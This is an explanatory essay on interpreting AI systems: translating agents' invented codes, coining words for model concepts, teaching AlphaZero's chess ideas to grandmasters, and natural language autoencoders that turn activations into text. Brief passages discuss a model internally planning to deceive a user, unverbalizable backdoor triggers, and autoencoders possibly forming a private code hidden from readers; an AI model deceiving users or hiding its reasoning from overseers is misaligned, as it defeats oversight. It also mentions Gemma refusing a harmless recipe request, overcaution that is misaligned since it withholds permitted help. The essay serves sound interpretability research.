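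Andreas and colleagues illustrate the choice of translation with three shapes, which we can take to be a triangle, a hexagon and a pentagon, all equally likely. One language has a word for each shape, while the other has only "few" (sides) for the triangle and "many" for the other two. A listener who hears "hexagon" gives the hexagon a probability of 1. A listener who hears "many" gives the hexagon and the pentagon ½ each, so the divergence of "many" from "hexagon" is log₂(1 ÷ ½), or 1 bit. "Few" rules out the hexagon, so its divergence is infinite. If people sometimes used "few" loosely, so that it left the hexagon a 5% chance, its divergence would be about 4.3 bits, and "many" would still be the better translation.

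The divergence depends on the direction of translation. Translating "many" as "hexagon" has an infinite divergence, because "hexagon" rules out the pentagon, which "many" allowed. A translation that is too vague has a finite divergence, while one that adds a false restriction can have an infinite one.

An interpreter can use this measure even when English has no word for the system's category. Suppose a listener learns from the lifespan system's flag that a case is one of 100 equally likely cases in the records, and the best English phrase fits those 100 and 300 others. The divergence is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The doctors would know how much the phrase leaves out but couldn't say what. Even a divergence of zero wouldn't guarantee a faithful paraphrase. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" differ in meaning, but they would lead a listener to almost the same beliefs about which animal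 the speaker had seen.

### How well the translations worked

The researchers tested their method on the driving game and on two games in which a speaker tells a listener which of two colours or two bird pictures is the target. To score the translations, they built a simulated human listener, which agreed with real people's judgments 83% of the time for colours and 77% for the other games. The table, with figures from *Translating Neuralese*, shows how often the simulated listener chose correctly between two possible answers, where guessing would score 50%.

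| Game | English messages from people | Agents' vectors, translated by matching beliefs | Agents' vectors, translated with the phrase people most often use in the same situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 83% | 86% | 72% |
| Birds | 77% | 75% | 57% |
| Driving | 77% | 57% | 45% |

For colours and birds, translated vectors were about as informative as human English. The agents seem to have found a better way to distinguish colours than people used, and translation preserved some of its advantage. The driving result is much weaker. Agents paired with recordings of human players completed 67% of games when the players' messages were translated into vectors, compared with 64% when the translations were random.

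The method could only choose a translation from a fixed list, so it always returned one, however poor. For birds, the list held the 50 most common two-word phrases in people's descriptions. If an agent had signalled the angle of a wing, the method would have translated the message as whichever of those phrases came closest.

### Later work on machine-invented codes

In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) studied agents that communicated successfully about pictures. They found that the agents had developed almost perfectly matching internal representations of the pictures, but that these didn't capture the conceptual properties of the objects shown. An English noun could therefore match the agents' messages on many pictures even if the agents didn't have the concept it names.

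*Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025) translates AI agents' invented codes into whole English sentences. The agents described photographs in messages of six symbols, drawn from a set of 64, so that a partner could pick the right photograph out of ten. The translation system learned from these messages and a separate collection of English captions, with no labels matching captions to messages.

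The translations usually captured the main object or theme of a photograph but lost finer details. One added "and a mouse" to a scene that contained no mouse, probably because the system had learned to produce captions of a certain length. On a program that scores how well a text fits an image, real captions scored 0.29, the best set of translations 0.19, and translations of meaningless messages from untrained agents 0.15. The best translations' gain over the meaningless messages was therefore less than a third of the gain that real captions achieved.

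Those scores compare the translations with the photographs and their captions, not with the messages. The researchers suspect that agents who had to tell one giraffe from nine others signalled features such as camera angle and background. An accurate translation of such a message would make a poor caption. The researchers propose a better test, in which a translation is translated back into the agents' code and the receiving agent judges whether the details survived.

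Each training run also seemed to produce a different code, since the translation system's performance on the same pictures was uncorrelated between runs. An interpreter who has deciphered one pair's code may have to start again with the next pair. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026), which extracts recurring patterns from such messages, still describes how to interpret them as little studied.

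Codes that language models invent are a different case, because the models already know English. *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language* (2026) investigates whether models can invent compact codes for arbitrary content when prompted to. In *GlossoGen* (2026), one agent reports an environmental failure and another replies with a coded procedure. The agents sometimes ask each other to explain a symbol such as "P6" or to write it out in plain form. An interpreter can ask them too, which was impossible with the agents of 2017, but would still need to check the answer against how the agents use the symbol.

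### Ineffability as lost information

Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, measure how much of a state a report leaves out. Their subject is human experience, which often seems impossible to put fully into words, but the mathematics applies to any state and any report of it. They define ineffability as

H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X;Y)

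H(X) is a listener's uncertainty about the state before hearing the report, I(X;Y) is the amount by which the report reduces it on average, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains. For the three shapes, H(X) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. A report of "few" or "many" removes 0.92 bits on average and leaves 0.67. A listener who hears "few" knows the shape. Two-thirds of the time, the listener hears "many" and still needs the answer to one more yes-or-no question to identify it.

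A person who reports seeing "a fat cat" leaves out its colour and pose. Ji and colleagues point out that *n* characters from an alphabet of 256 carry at most 8*n* bits, so a 100-character sentence carries at most 800 bits, very little compared with the activity of billions of neurons. An activation of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each could carry 64,000 bits, but activations can convey much less information than their capacity allows. The agents that Gazzaev and colleagues trained used 512 numbers to convey one of ten slots, which takes 3.3 bits.

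Low information loss doesn't guarantee similar content either. Ji and colleagues imagine that whenever Alice thinks and talks about tennis, Bob thinks about Beethoven. Someone who knew this pattern could infer Alice's thought from Bob's, so H(X|Y) would be low, even though Bob has badly misunderstood her. The belief-matching method would detect this mistake, because it is based on what English phrases ordinarily lead listeners to believe.

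For communication between people, Ji and colleagues prefer a different measure, the length of the shortest computer program that could reconstruct Alice's state from Bob's. Getting from Beethoven to tennis would take a long program. This measure is closer to what people mean by failing to convey something, but no general procedure can calculate it.

They also prove an upper limit on how much worse it is to interpret Alice's words with a mind like Bob's than with her own. This limit grows with the difference between the two minds, which suggests that another copy of a model might recover more from its messages than a human reader could.

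### Close for one purpose, misleading for another

Andreas and colleagues use the three shapes to show that the best translation depends on its purpose. Suppose the listener only has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small". "Few" is then the best translation of "hexagon", because it makes the listener think of the large triangle and pull the correct lever. But it gives them a false belief about the shape. The researchers chose to match beliefs because they wanted people to both understand the agents and cooperate with them.

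They also proved that matching beliefs partly protects success. If rewards run from 0 to 1, an ideal listener loses at most √(2D) on average, where D is the divergence measured using natural logarithms. A divergence of 0.02 limits the average loss to 0.2. When "hexagon" is translated as "many", however, D is 0.69 and the limit is 1.18, which exceeds the maximum reward and so guarantees nothing.

The doctors face a similar choice. If "weakened by infection" fits 95 of every 100 patients the AI flags, the phrase could be a good guide to whom to examine. But it doesn't fit the high-pressure system, which may be the best clue to why people are dying, and curing the infections might not save anyone.

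Averaging can also hide rare failures. If a phrase matches perfectly in 999 of 1,000 equally likely contexts and is off by 10 bits in the other, its average divergence is only 0.01 bits. The average is the wrong measure to use if that one context is an emergency.

A paraphrase that works in familiar situations can also fail in new ones. The human players in the driving game used only five road layouts. Suppose the roads in all five crossed at the same square. A vector that meant "I am on that square" would produce the same beliefs as the English phrase "I am at the crossing". The translation would be wrong on a sixth layout with the crossing elsewhere, and a driver who relied on it could crash. More games on the old layouts would not reveal the mistake, just as seeing more green emeralds cannot settle whether a word means "green" or "grue". The interpreter has to create situations in which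 the candidate translations lead to different beliefs.

The forum post *Reflections on Neuralese* objects that the 2017 method suits cooperative speakers. A model asked to write secure code might have one internal state that means "I'm going to faithfully implement this code" and another that means it will deceive the user. Both arise from the same request, so a translator that recovers only the request would translate them identically. An interpreter could avoid this by including the model's plans in its situation, but would need examples in which those plans were already known.

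## Can people learn a model's concepts instead of translating them?

An interpreter who finds every approximate paraphrase too misleading can try to learn the system's concept instead. Cappelen and Dever call this integration, because the interpreter starts to use the system's contents. Kuhn describes historians doing something similar when they learn to use "phlogiston" rather than replace it with a modern term.

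### Two ways to borrow a word

Suppose a red light flashes whenever the lifespan system finds its factor in a patient, and the doctors introduce the word "gloobish" for what the system has found. Cappelen and Dever distinguish two things the doctors could be doing.

Semantic deference defines a word by reference to the system. "Gloobish" means "has the feature that the system picks out when its red light flashes". Anyone can define a word this way, but doing so teaches them little. Someone who knows no Greek could likewise define "iliadic" as meaning whatever the opening words of the *Iliad* mean in Greek. They could then use "iliadic" in a sentence, but would know no more about Achilles than someone who copied out the Greek in quotation marks.

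In metasemantic deference, the doctors' reliance on the system helps to fix what "gloobish" means but isn't part of the meaning. If the system is picking out some property P, then "gloobish" means P. People often borrow words from each other this way. Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still meant elm, not "tree that experts call an elm", because he used it as experts did and would have let them correct him.

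The two kinds of deference give different results if a technician rewires the light so that it flashes for tall patients. With semantic deference, tall patients are now gloobish, whereas with metasemantic deference, "gloobish" keeps its original meaning and the light has become unreliable.

Only metasemantic deference would bring the alien content into English, and Cappelen and Dever have two doubts about whether it is possible. First, deferring to someone may involve respecting them and thinking they know more about the subject, but it may not make sense to respect an AI system, and the system may not know anything. Second, even if deference fixes meanings among humans, it might not let English speakers borrow a meaning from an alien language. Borrowing might require some other kind of deference, or it might be impossible.

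There may be other routes, depending on what gives the system's outputs their meaning. If the meaning comes from causal contact with other users of the language, the doctors might only have to interact with the system for a while. If it comes from conventions of truthfulness and trust, the system may be unable to take part in those conventions.

Even when deference gives people a word for a concept, they still have to learn to recognize instances of it. Putnam could talk about elms but couldn't find one in a wood, and the doctors could make true statements about gloobish patients but would still need the light to identify them. Researchers have worked on both problems.

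### The case for new words

In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently. Each has concepts the other lacks, and even concepts that seem shared probably differ in detail. They conclude that understanding AI is a communication problem, and that people and machines both need neologisms, new words for concepts that existing vocabulary does not cover.

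A useful new word needs the right level of detail. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table, and "thing" applies to so much that it conveys almost nothing. New words can also keep researchers from seeing human concepts where there are none. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron", a single unit in a network whose activity tracked how positive or negative a text was. Hewitt and colleagues would give the unit's concept a new name, as a reminder that it overlaps with sentiment but probably differs from it in ways nobody has worked out yet.

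One objection is that the gap will close by itself, since larger models have come to share more of our concepts. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap may have narrowed while machines were catching up with people, but is likely to widen as machines overtake them. Overtaking people doesn't necessarily widen the gap, though, since early chess engines beat the best players by calculating much further with concepts that people had programmed into them.

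Another objection is that a complete map of a network's circuits would make new words unnecessary. They answer that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still don't fully understand it. They grant that any concept may have a long English description, so their case for new words depends on convenience and doesn't require concepts that English can't express. They also accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, as the doctors do with "gloobish".

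In one of their small experiments, the researchers tried to name a model's own standard for judging answers. Gemma, an open Google model, wrote several answers to each question and scored them. The researchers then trained a new word to stand for whatever distinguished the answers that Gemma scored highly. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" what the word meant, Gemma scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not". Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" what the word meant, Gemma refused on safety grounds. Refusals were often the answers it scored lowest. The new word helped reveal this feature of Gemma's standard, though the feature is easy to describe in English.

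### Teaching a model a word and asking what it means

*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea more thoroughly. A language model first converts each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers added a new word to a small version of Gemma and trained only that word's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before unless someone uses the word.

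For each concept, they took 700 questions and added "Give me a … answer" to each, with the new word in the gap. They paired each question with answers that showed the concept and answers that didn't. The new word's embedding began as a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word, either "accurate" or "single", and training adjusted it to make the answers that showed the concept more likely.

The score measures how far the new word moves Gemma's answers from its ordinary answers toward the training answers, as a percentage of the total distance. For the single-sentence concept, for example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training answers averaged 1.2. The new word brought Gemma's average down to about 2, which is 98% of the way.

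The training examples never described the concepts, but Gemma could often describe them when asked. One description of the word for incorrect answers included the phrase "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers asked Gemma twelve questions about each word, and a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies into a definition. They also asked for synonyms. They tested the definitions and synonyms with "plug-in evaluation", which means replacing the new word in a request with its definition or synonym and measuring whether the answers change in the same way.

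| Concept | New word | Written definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Incorrect answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The definitions scored nearly as well as the words on average, but a high-scoring definition can still be wrong. The training answers for the last concept were meant to be factually wrong or fatally flawed. The definition instead included instructions to reply with a random word or a random string of characters. It scored higher than the training answers, presumably because gibberish is never a correct answer.

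The replies could also reveal a concept without describing it. When asked about the word for frequent use of "like", Gemma incorrectly described answers that focus on individual elements, but many of its replies were full of "like". Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini detected this pattern and included it in the definition. Some synonyms seem to reflect the embedding's starting point. Each embedding for "like" and incorrect answers began as a copy of the one for "single". Gemma's synonyms included "solitary" and "lone" for the "like" concept, and "small" and "tiny" for incorrect answers.

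The researchers chose concepts that they could already state in English, which let them check the results. In a further experiment, the new word stood for answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. People can define this property, but they can't easily detect it by reading an answer. The new word produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt. A person can therefore use the word to get these answers without knowing how to recognise them.

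In these experiments, Gemma could read the new words but not write them. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) let another model, Mistral 7B, write them too. When asked about a word for child-friendly answers, Mistral sometimes coined words such as "Poornessily", perhaps in failed attempts to produce the new word. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) has since trained new words that a model can also use in its replies.

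### Synonyms that only machines share

In an early experiment, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for ten synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers. Gemma falsely replied that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and it included "lack" among the synonyms. The researchers took this for a failure until they tried asking for "a lack answer". That request reduced Gemma's tiramisu recipe to a list of three ingredients followed by "Repeat", and it cut the average length of Gemma's answers from 42.9 sentences to 15.8.

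The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never encountered the new embedding. Its median answer length fell from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because people see them as unrelated, but they have similar effects on models. Another example is "unrivaled", which made Gemma's answers more flattering.

*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, an account of the same work, adds that asking Gemma directly for a single-sentence answer doesn't produce the clipped tone that both "lack" and the new word produce. So "lack" described something about the training answers that the researchers' label did not.

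These synonyms are less mysterious than the name suggests. "Lack" moved answers only about 65% of the way to the training answers, and a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that it should leave things out. But the strangeness of the request can't explain the whole effect, because "record", another of Gemma's supposed synonyms, barely changed the length of its answers.

Plug-in evaluation measures whether two expressions affect a model in similar ways, whereas a paraphrase must have the right meaning in the interpreter's language. "Lack" does fairly well in plug-in evaluation but fails as a paraphrase, because an English speaker told that the new word means "lack" would misunderstand it. So when a model defines its own concept in English, some of the words may affect it through associations that readers don't share. Researchers could check for this by giving people the definition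 and asking them to pick out answers that fit the concept.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people AlphaZero's chess concepts without putting them into words. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without using human games. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers looked for concepts in four steps.

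1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move.
2. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected. They then looked for a vector *v*, consisting mostly of zeros, such that *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ at each step, where *z*⁺ is the activation on the preferred line and *z*⁻ the activation on a rejected one. (The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results.) For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.
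3. They kept only concepts that they could teach to another network. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions. It trained on some examples and faced a test on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They tried to reconstruct each remaining vector from activations on positions in AlphaZero's games, and again from activations on positions in human games. They kept the vector if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed another 27.1%.

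The last step is weaker evidence of novelty than it may seem. Both sets of activations came from AlphaZero's network, so the comparison shows only that human games bring out the concept less in that network. Some human players may still have the concept.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, names the four grandmasters who took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers never told the players which concept a puzzle illustrated.

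| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level for three and fell for two. For one concept, a player's score rose from zero out of four to two out of four. In that concept's first puzzle, the player moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moves the bishop to the same square by a detour that provokes a pawn move and weakens the black king, making a queen sacrifice possible later. In another puzzle, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice that exposes AlphaZero's own king.

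Schut and colleagues describe this concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, but they admit it isn't obvious exactly what the examples share. They also warn that any English description will make a new concept sound like familiar ones.

### The concept or a neighbour of it?

The players improved, but seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged them to look for counterintuitive moves in general rather than taught them its concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think players at this level are less susceptible because they routinely look for such moves. The researchers trained some networks on random positions from AlphaZero's games for comparison, but they had no such comparison for the grandmasters, so they could not measure this effect.

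The players may also have learned more than their scores show. According to the 2023 version, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles and then chose a different move.

Even a player who learned something specific might have learned a similar concept instead of AlphaZero's. Someone who concluded "provoke a weakness before starting the main plan" could solve several of the same puzzles, and four test puzzles are too few to distinguish that rule from AlphaZero's concept. The researchers could use the vector to find positions that look similar but don't fit the concept, and see whether players apply the idea there too. They could also mix positions from several concepts and ask players to sort them by concept.

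An exact match between the players' concept and AlphaZero's may be too much to ask, since even two grandmasters probably don't mean exactly the same thing by "initiative". If the players coined a word for what they had learned, its meaning would depend partly on whose corrections they accepted. It would mean the neighbouring concept if they relied on their own judgment, but it might mean AlphaZero's concept if they deferred to AlphaZero, even though they understood that concept imperfectly. Putnam, similarly, meant elms by "elm" although he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, because he deferred to people who could.

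Cappelen and Dever's doubt about respecting an AI seems less serious here, because chess players already accept corrections from engines simply because they consider the engines more reliable than themselves. But an engine corrects moves, and a move can be best for many reasons, so the correction doesn't show whether a position falls under the concept. To find that out, players would have to defer to the researchers' vector, which fits AlphaZero's choices but may not correspond to a single concept that AlphaZero uses.

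## How much of a model's internal state can English text carry?

Teaching people a model's concepts one at a time is slow, and unnecessary wherever English can already express them. Natural language autoencoders can help estimate how much of a model's internal state English can express. Each consists of two models, one that turns an activation into text and one that rebuilds the activation from that text alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more information about it the text must have carried.

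### From numbers to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe autoencoders they built for three Claude models and several open ones. They start with three copies of a language model. The first is the target, the model they want to understand, and they leave it unchanged. The second becomes the verbalizer. It receives a prompt in which one of the target's activations replaces a word, and writes an explanation of a few short paragraphs. The third, cut off at the layer the activation came from, becomes the reconstructor. It reads the explanation and produces a list of numbers.

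An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore train the pair in two stages.

1. **Warm start.** Claude reads a piece of text up to the point where the activation was taken and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.
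2. **Joint training.** The verbalizer writes its own explanations, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild each activation from them. Training makes explanations that lead to close reconstructions more likely, and adjusts the reconstructor to come closer next time. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from the way it wrote after the warm start.

For a text that broke off at "the Annals of the Jos", Claude wrote in its summary that the name of the Joseon dynasty needed completing and that a formal history was about to describe a cabinet meeting. The verbalizer therefore begins by imitating the guesses of a model that was given the text but not the activation.

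Joint training minimises the loss

L = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

where *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the reconstruction, and ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their matching numbers. To make the result easier to read, the researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L ÷ V

V is the loss of a system that ignores the text and always outputs the average activation. That system scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The warm start alone typically scores 0.3 to 0.4, and the trained autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, joint training took a day and a half on sixteen high-end chips and raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71.

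### What a score of 0.7 means

If V is 100, a score of 0.7 means L is 30. L and V are squared distances, so the reconstruction is typically √0.3, or about 55%, as far from the original as the average activation is. That is much better than guessing but far from exact.

If one pair of models scores 0.7 through readable text, English can carry at least 70% of the variance in the activations, and a better pair might get more through. The score weights each difference in the activations by its size rather than its importance, so the text may not capture 70% of what they mean. Suppose a language model had the lifespan system's category, and whether a case belongs to it accounted for 1% of the variance. An explanation could leave the category out and lose only 0.01 from its score.

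Scores are also a poor guide to which explanations are useful. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower throughout training than those for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether explanations reveal known facts. Differences between the models make this comparison uncertain. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) followed autoencoders for the open model Qwen3-8B through long training runs. The explanations at first got better at naming a plausible technique behind the model's answer to a mathematics problem and at revealing when an author had written a passage of prose. Both skills then declined while reconstruction kept improving. The researchers suggest that facts that help more with reconstruction displace those that help little.

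They also trained a reconstructor on only the last twelve tokens (words or pieces of words) of the original text. It scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for one of their full autoencoders. A twelve-token quotation is readable, but an interpreter learns from it only what the model has just read.

### The missing part

The remaining 0.3 could have several ordinary explanations, which different experiments could test, so it would be a mistake to treat it as content that English can't express.

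| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise that the model ignores | Replace activations with their reconstructions as the model runs | The model behaves as before on many kinds of input |
| Too little text | Allow longer explanations | The score keeps rising with length |
| A fault of the verbalizer | Train a simple classifier directly on the activations | The classifier finds ordinary facts that the explanations omit |
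| A fault of the reconstructor | Train a new reconstructor on the same explanations | The score rises although the text is unchanged |
| Content that English lacks | Add a new word and let training settle its meaning | The word raises the score more than the same amount of extra English does |

Some of the loss must occur because the text is too short to specify every number in an activation. Explanations of Claude's activations are less than 500 tokens long. If each token comes from a vocabulary of 100,000, 500 tokens can carry at most about 8,300 bits, while an activation of 4,000 numbers at 16 bits each could hold 64,000.

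There is also good evidence that models which describe activations can miss things that are easy to say. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained language models to play a version of Taboo, giving hints about a secret word such as "moon" without saying it. They then used activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In the clearest case, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with the same secret named it only 35% of the time, although a simple classifier could still detect the word inside the oracle. Because the secret was an English word, the failure came from the oracle and not from a limit of English.

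Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that some information may be "unverbalizable", meaning that a model cannot put it into words. Their example is a model with a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off), which may be unable to state its own trigger. But the trigger could be an ordinary English phrase, so information that a model cannot verbalize is not necessarily alien content, which English cannot express.

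The last experiment in the table borrows the idea of training a neologism. After a positive result, researchers would still have to show that the target uses whatever the new word stands for, since the word could mark a recurring pattern of noise. They would then have to try describing what the word stands for in English at greater length.

### Ordinary English or a private code

The training loss doesn't require explanations to mean anything. Because the verbalizer and reconstructor train together, they could develop a code in which, for example, the number of commas indicated the topic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by rewriting the explanations before passing them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, and these drops didn't grow over training. Translation would have broken a code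 based on commas or particular English words. Removing contradictory claims or compressing the text to two or three sentences lowered the score much more, but these rewrites also removed information.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found much the same with an autoencoder for the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Having another model rewrite an explanation without changing its meaning did only 2.1% as much damage as substituting the explanation of a different activation. So the text seems to carry information mostly through its ordinary meaning.

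The warm start and the penalty for drifting away from it keep the explanations in English. Reconstruction alone does not reward ordinary meaning. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the score went up, so a text can carry an activation well and still be unreadable. The garbling does not suggest that the activations had alien content, since readable explanations also reached high scores once the researchers added the warm start.

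### Right themes, wrong details

Explanations that convey information through their ordinary meaning can still be false. Anthropic reports an explanation with the false claim that the original text included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Such confabulations are common. To study them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split explanations of Claude Opus 4.6's activations into separate claims and check each against the original text.

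Claims about the general theme of a text were true more often than claims about names or details. Most false claims were at least related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation included the false claim that the text mentioned a source called the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Claims that recurred in the explanations of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true than claims that appeared once. The researchers therefore read explanations for their themes and give more weight to repeated claims.

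They also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting true claims did more harm than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims did more harm than deleting unrelated ones. Because these differences are averages, they can't show whether a particular claim is true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even though false claims tended to help the reconstruction less.

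A wrong name can persist in an explanation because it still conveys the right theme. For example, the name of the wrong Korean king still indicates to a reconstructor that the text is about Korean history. The forum post *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation* reports that most names in explanations of one Qwen model's activations were false. Adding a reward for names that appear in the source text changed the wording of the explanations but had little effect on the reconstructions.

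Rewarding accuracy made explanations vaguer when Bazzani and Mossing had a language model penalise false claims throughout training. For example, one text announced an event for students of Korean, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary autoencoder's explanation wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The explanation from the autoencoder trained for accuracy described an "academic event or presentation", probably at a university, which is safer but much less informative. Applying the accuracy reward only briefly at the end of training made more of the checkable claims true and added little vagueness.

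### Picking out a state without describing it

All these checks test claims about the text, but an interpreter usually wants to know what the model is doing with the text. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction cannot test claims about what the model is doing. They imagine an explanation that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that this state is the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. If someone replaced the second with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words changed the reconstruction, whether or not the new claim was true.

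An explanation can pick out the right activation while misdescribing what it represents. Šekrst and Geld compare this to Kripke's point that a description can fix what a term refers to without giving its meaning. For example, people once used a stick in Paris to fix the length of a metre, but "metre" never meant "as long as that stick".

They also think the deletion experiment shows that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the right topic rather than to whether it is true. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a false claim about a Korean king also implies something true about the topic, and deleting the claim removes the true information along with the false. Denamganaï made a finer comparison by changing one claim at a time. The original explanation gave a closer reconstruction than explanations of other activations in all 320 comparisons. But it beat the copies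 with one claim changed only 60.2% of the time, which is statistically hard to distinguish from guessing. Changing one claim moved the reconstruction only 0.06 degrees further from the true activation, compared with nearly 24 degrees for substituting another activation's explanation.

This result is probably somewhat too pessimistic. Denamganaï assumed that the original explanations were true, but autoencoders confabulate so much that some edits must have replaced one false claim with another. In those cases, even a perfect judge would have no reason to prefer the original. The test also covered only 35 conversations. Still, the result supports the main point that a good reconstruction is weak evidence for any single sentence in the explanation.

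Experiments that change an activation provide better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The explanation of the activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that Claude had already planned its rhyme. The researchers edited the explanation to mention a mouse and cheese instead, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to Claude's activation. About half the time, Claude's rhyme changed as they intended, usually to "mouse" or "house". As Šekrst and Geld would insist, it was this change in behaviour, and not the reconstruction score, that showed the explanation had identified something that influenced the next line.

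### Other ways to read an activation

A sparse autoencoder, an older tool, rebuilds an activation by adding together a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers label each direction by looking at the texts in which it is most active. The method's simplicity leaves less room for invented details, but the list is fixed once training ends, and someone still has to interpret each direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that natural language explanations generally agreed with the directions active at the same point but were often more specific.

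In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on about a million examples to answer questions about activations. An interpreter can ask such an oracle for the one fact they care about, but the question may suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained oracles and found that rewording a question could shift scores by ten percentage points in either direction. When asked about an activation from a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle produced a made-up story about making brand names memorable.

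Oracles also tend to answer whether or not they have good evidence. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared five ways to estimate how much to trust an oracle's answer. For free-text answers, the best method was to sample twenty answers and count how many agreed. But agreement can't reveal an error that an oracle makes consistently, as when the oracles failed to report their secret word.

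### Whose knowledge is it?

A verbalizer's correct description might not come from the target. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined two earlier methods for turning activations into text. In a common test, the target reads a text that mentions, for example, a country, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency. With Llama 3 as both target and verbalizer, the better method answered 64% of such questions correctly. Llama 3 also answered 64% correctly when it read the text and saw no activations. Reconstructing the text from the activations and answering from the reconstruction worked about as well on most tasks when the researchers had activations for the whole text. A verbalizer could therefore pass these tests by recovering the input and using its own general knowledge.

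The researchers then taught a target model invented facts about imaginary people. Verbalizers that hadn't learned these facts got every question wrong. When the researchers taught the facts to the verbalizer instead of the target, the verbalizer answered correctly 12% to 50% of the time. The target had never learned those answers, so they must have come from the verbalizer.

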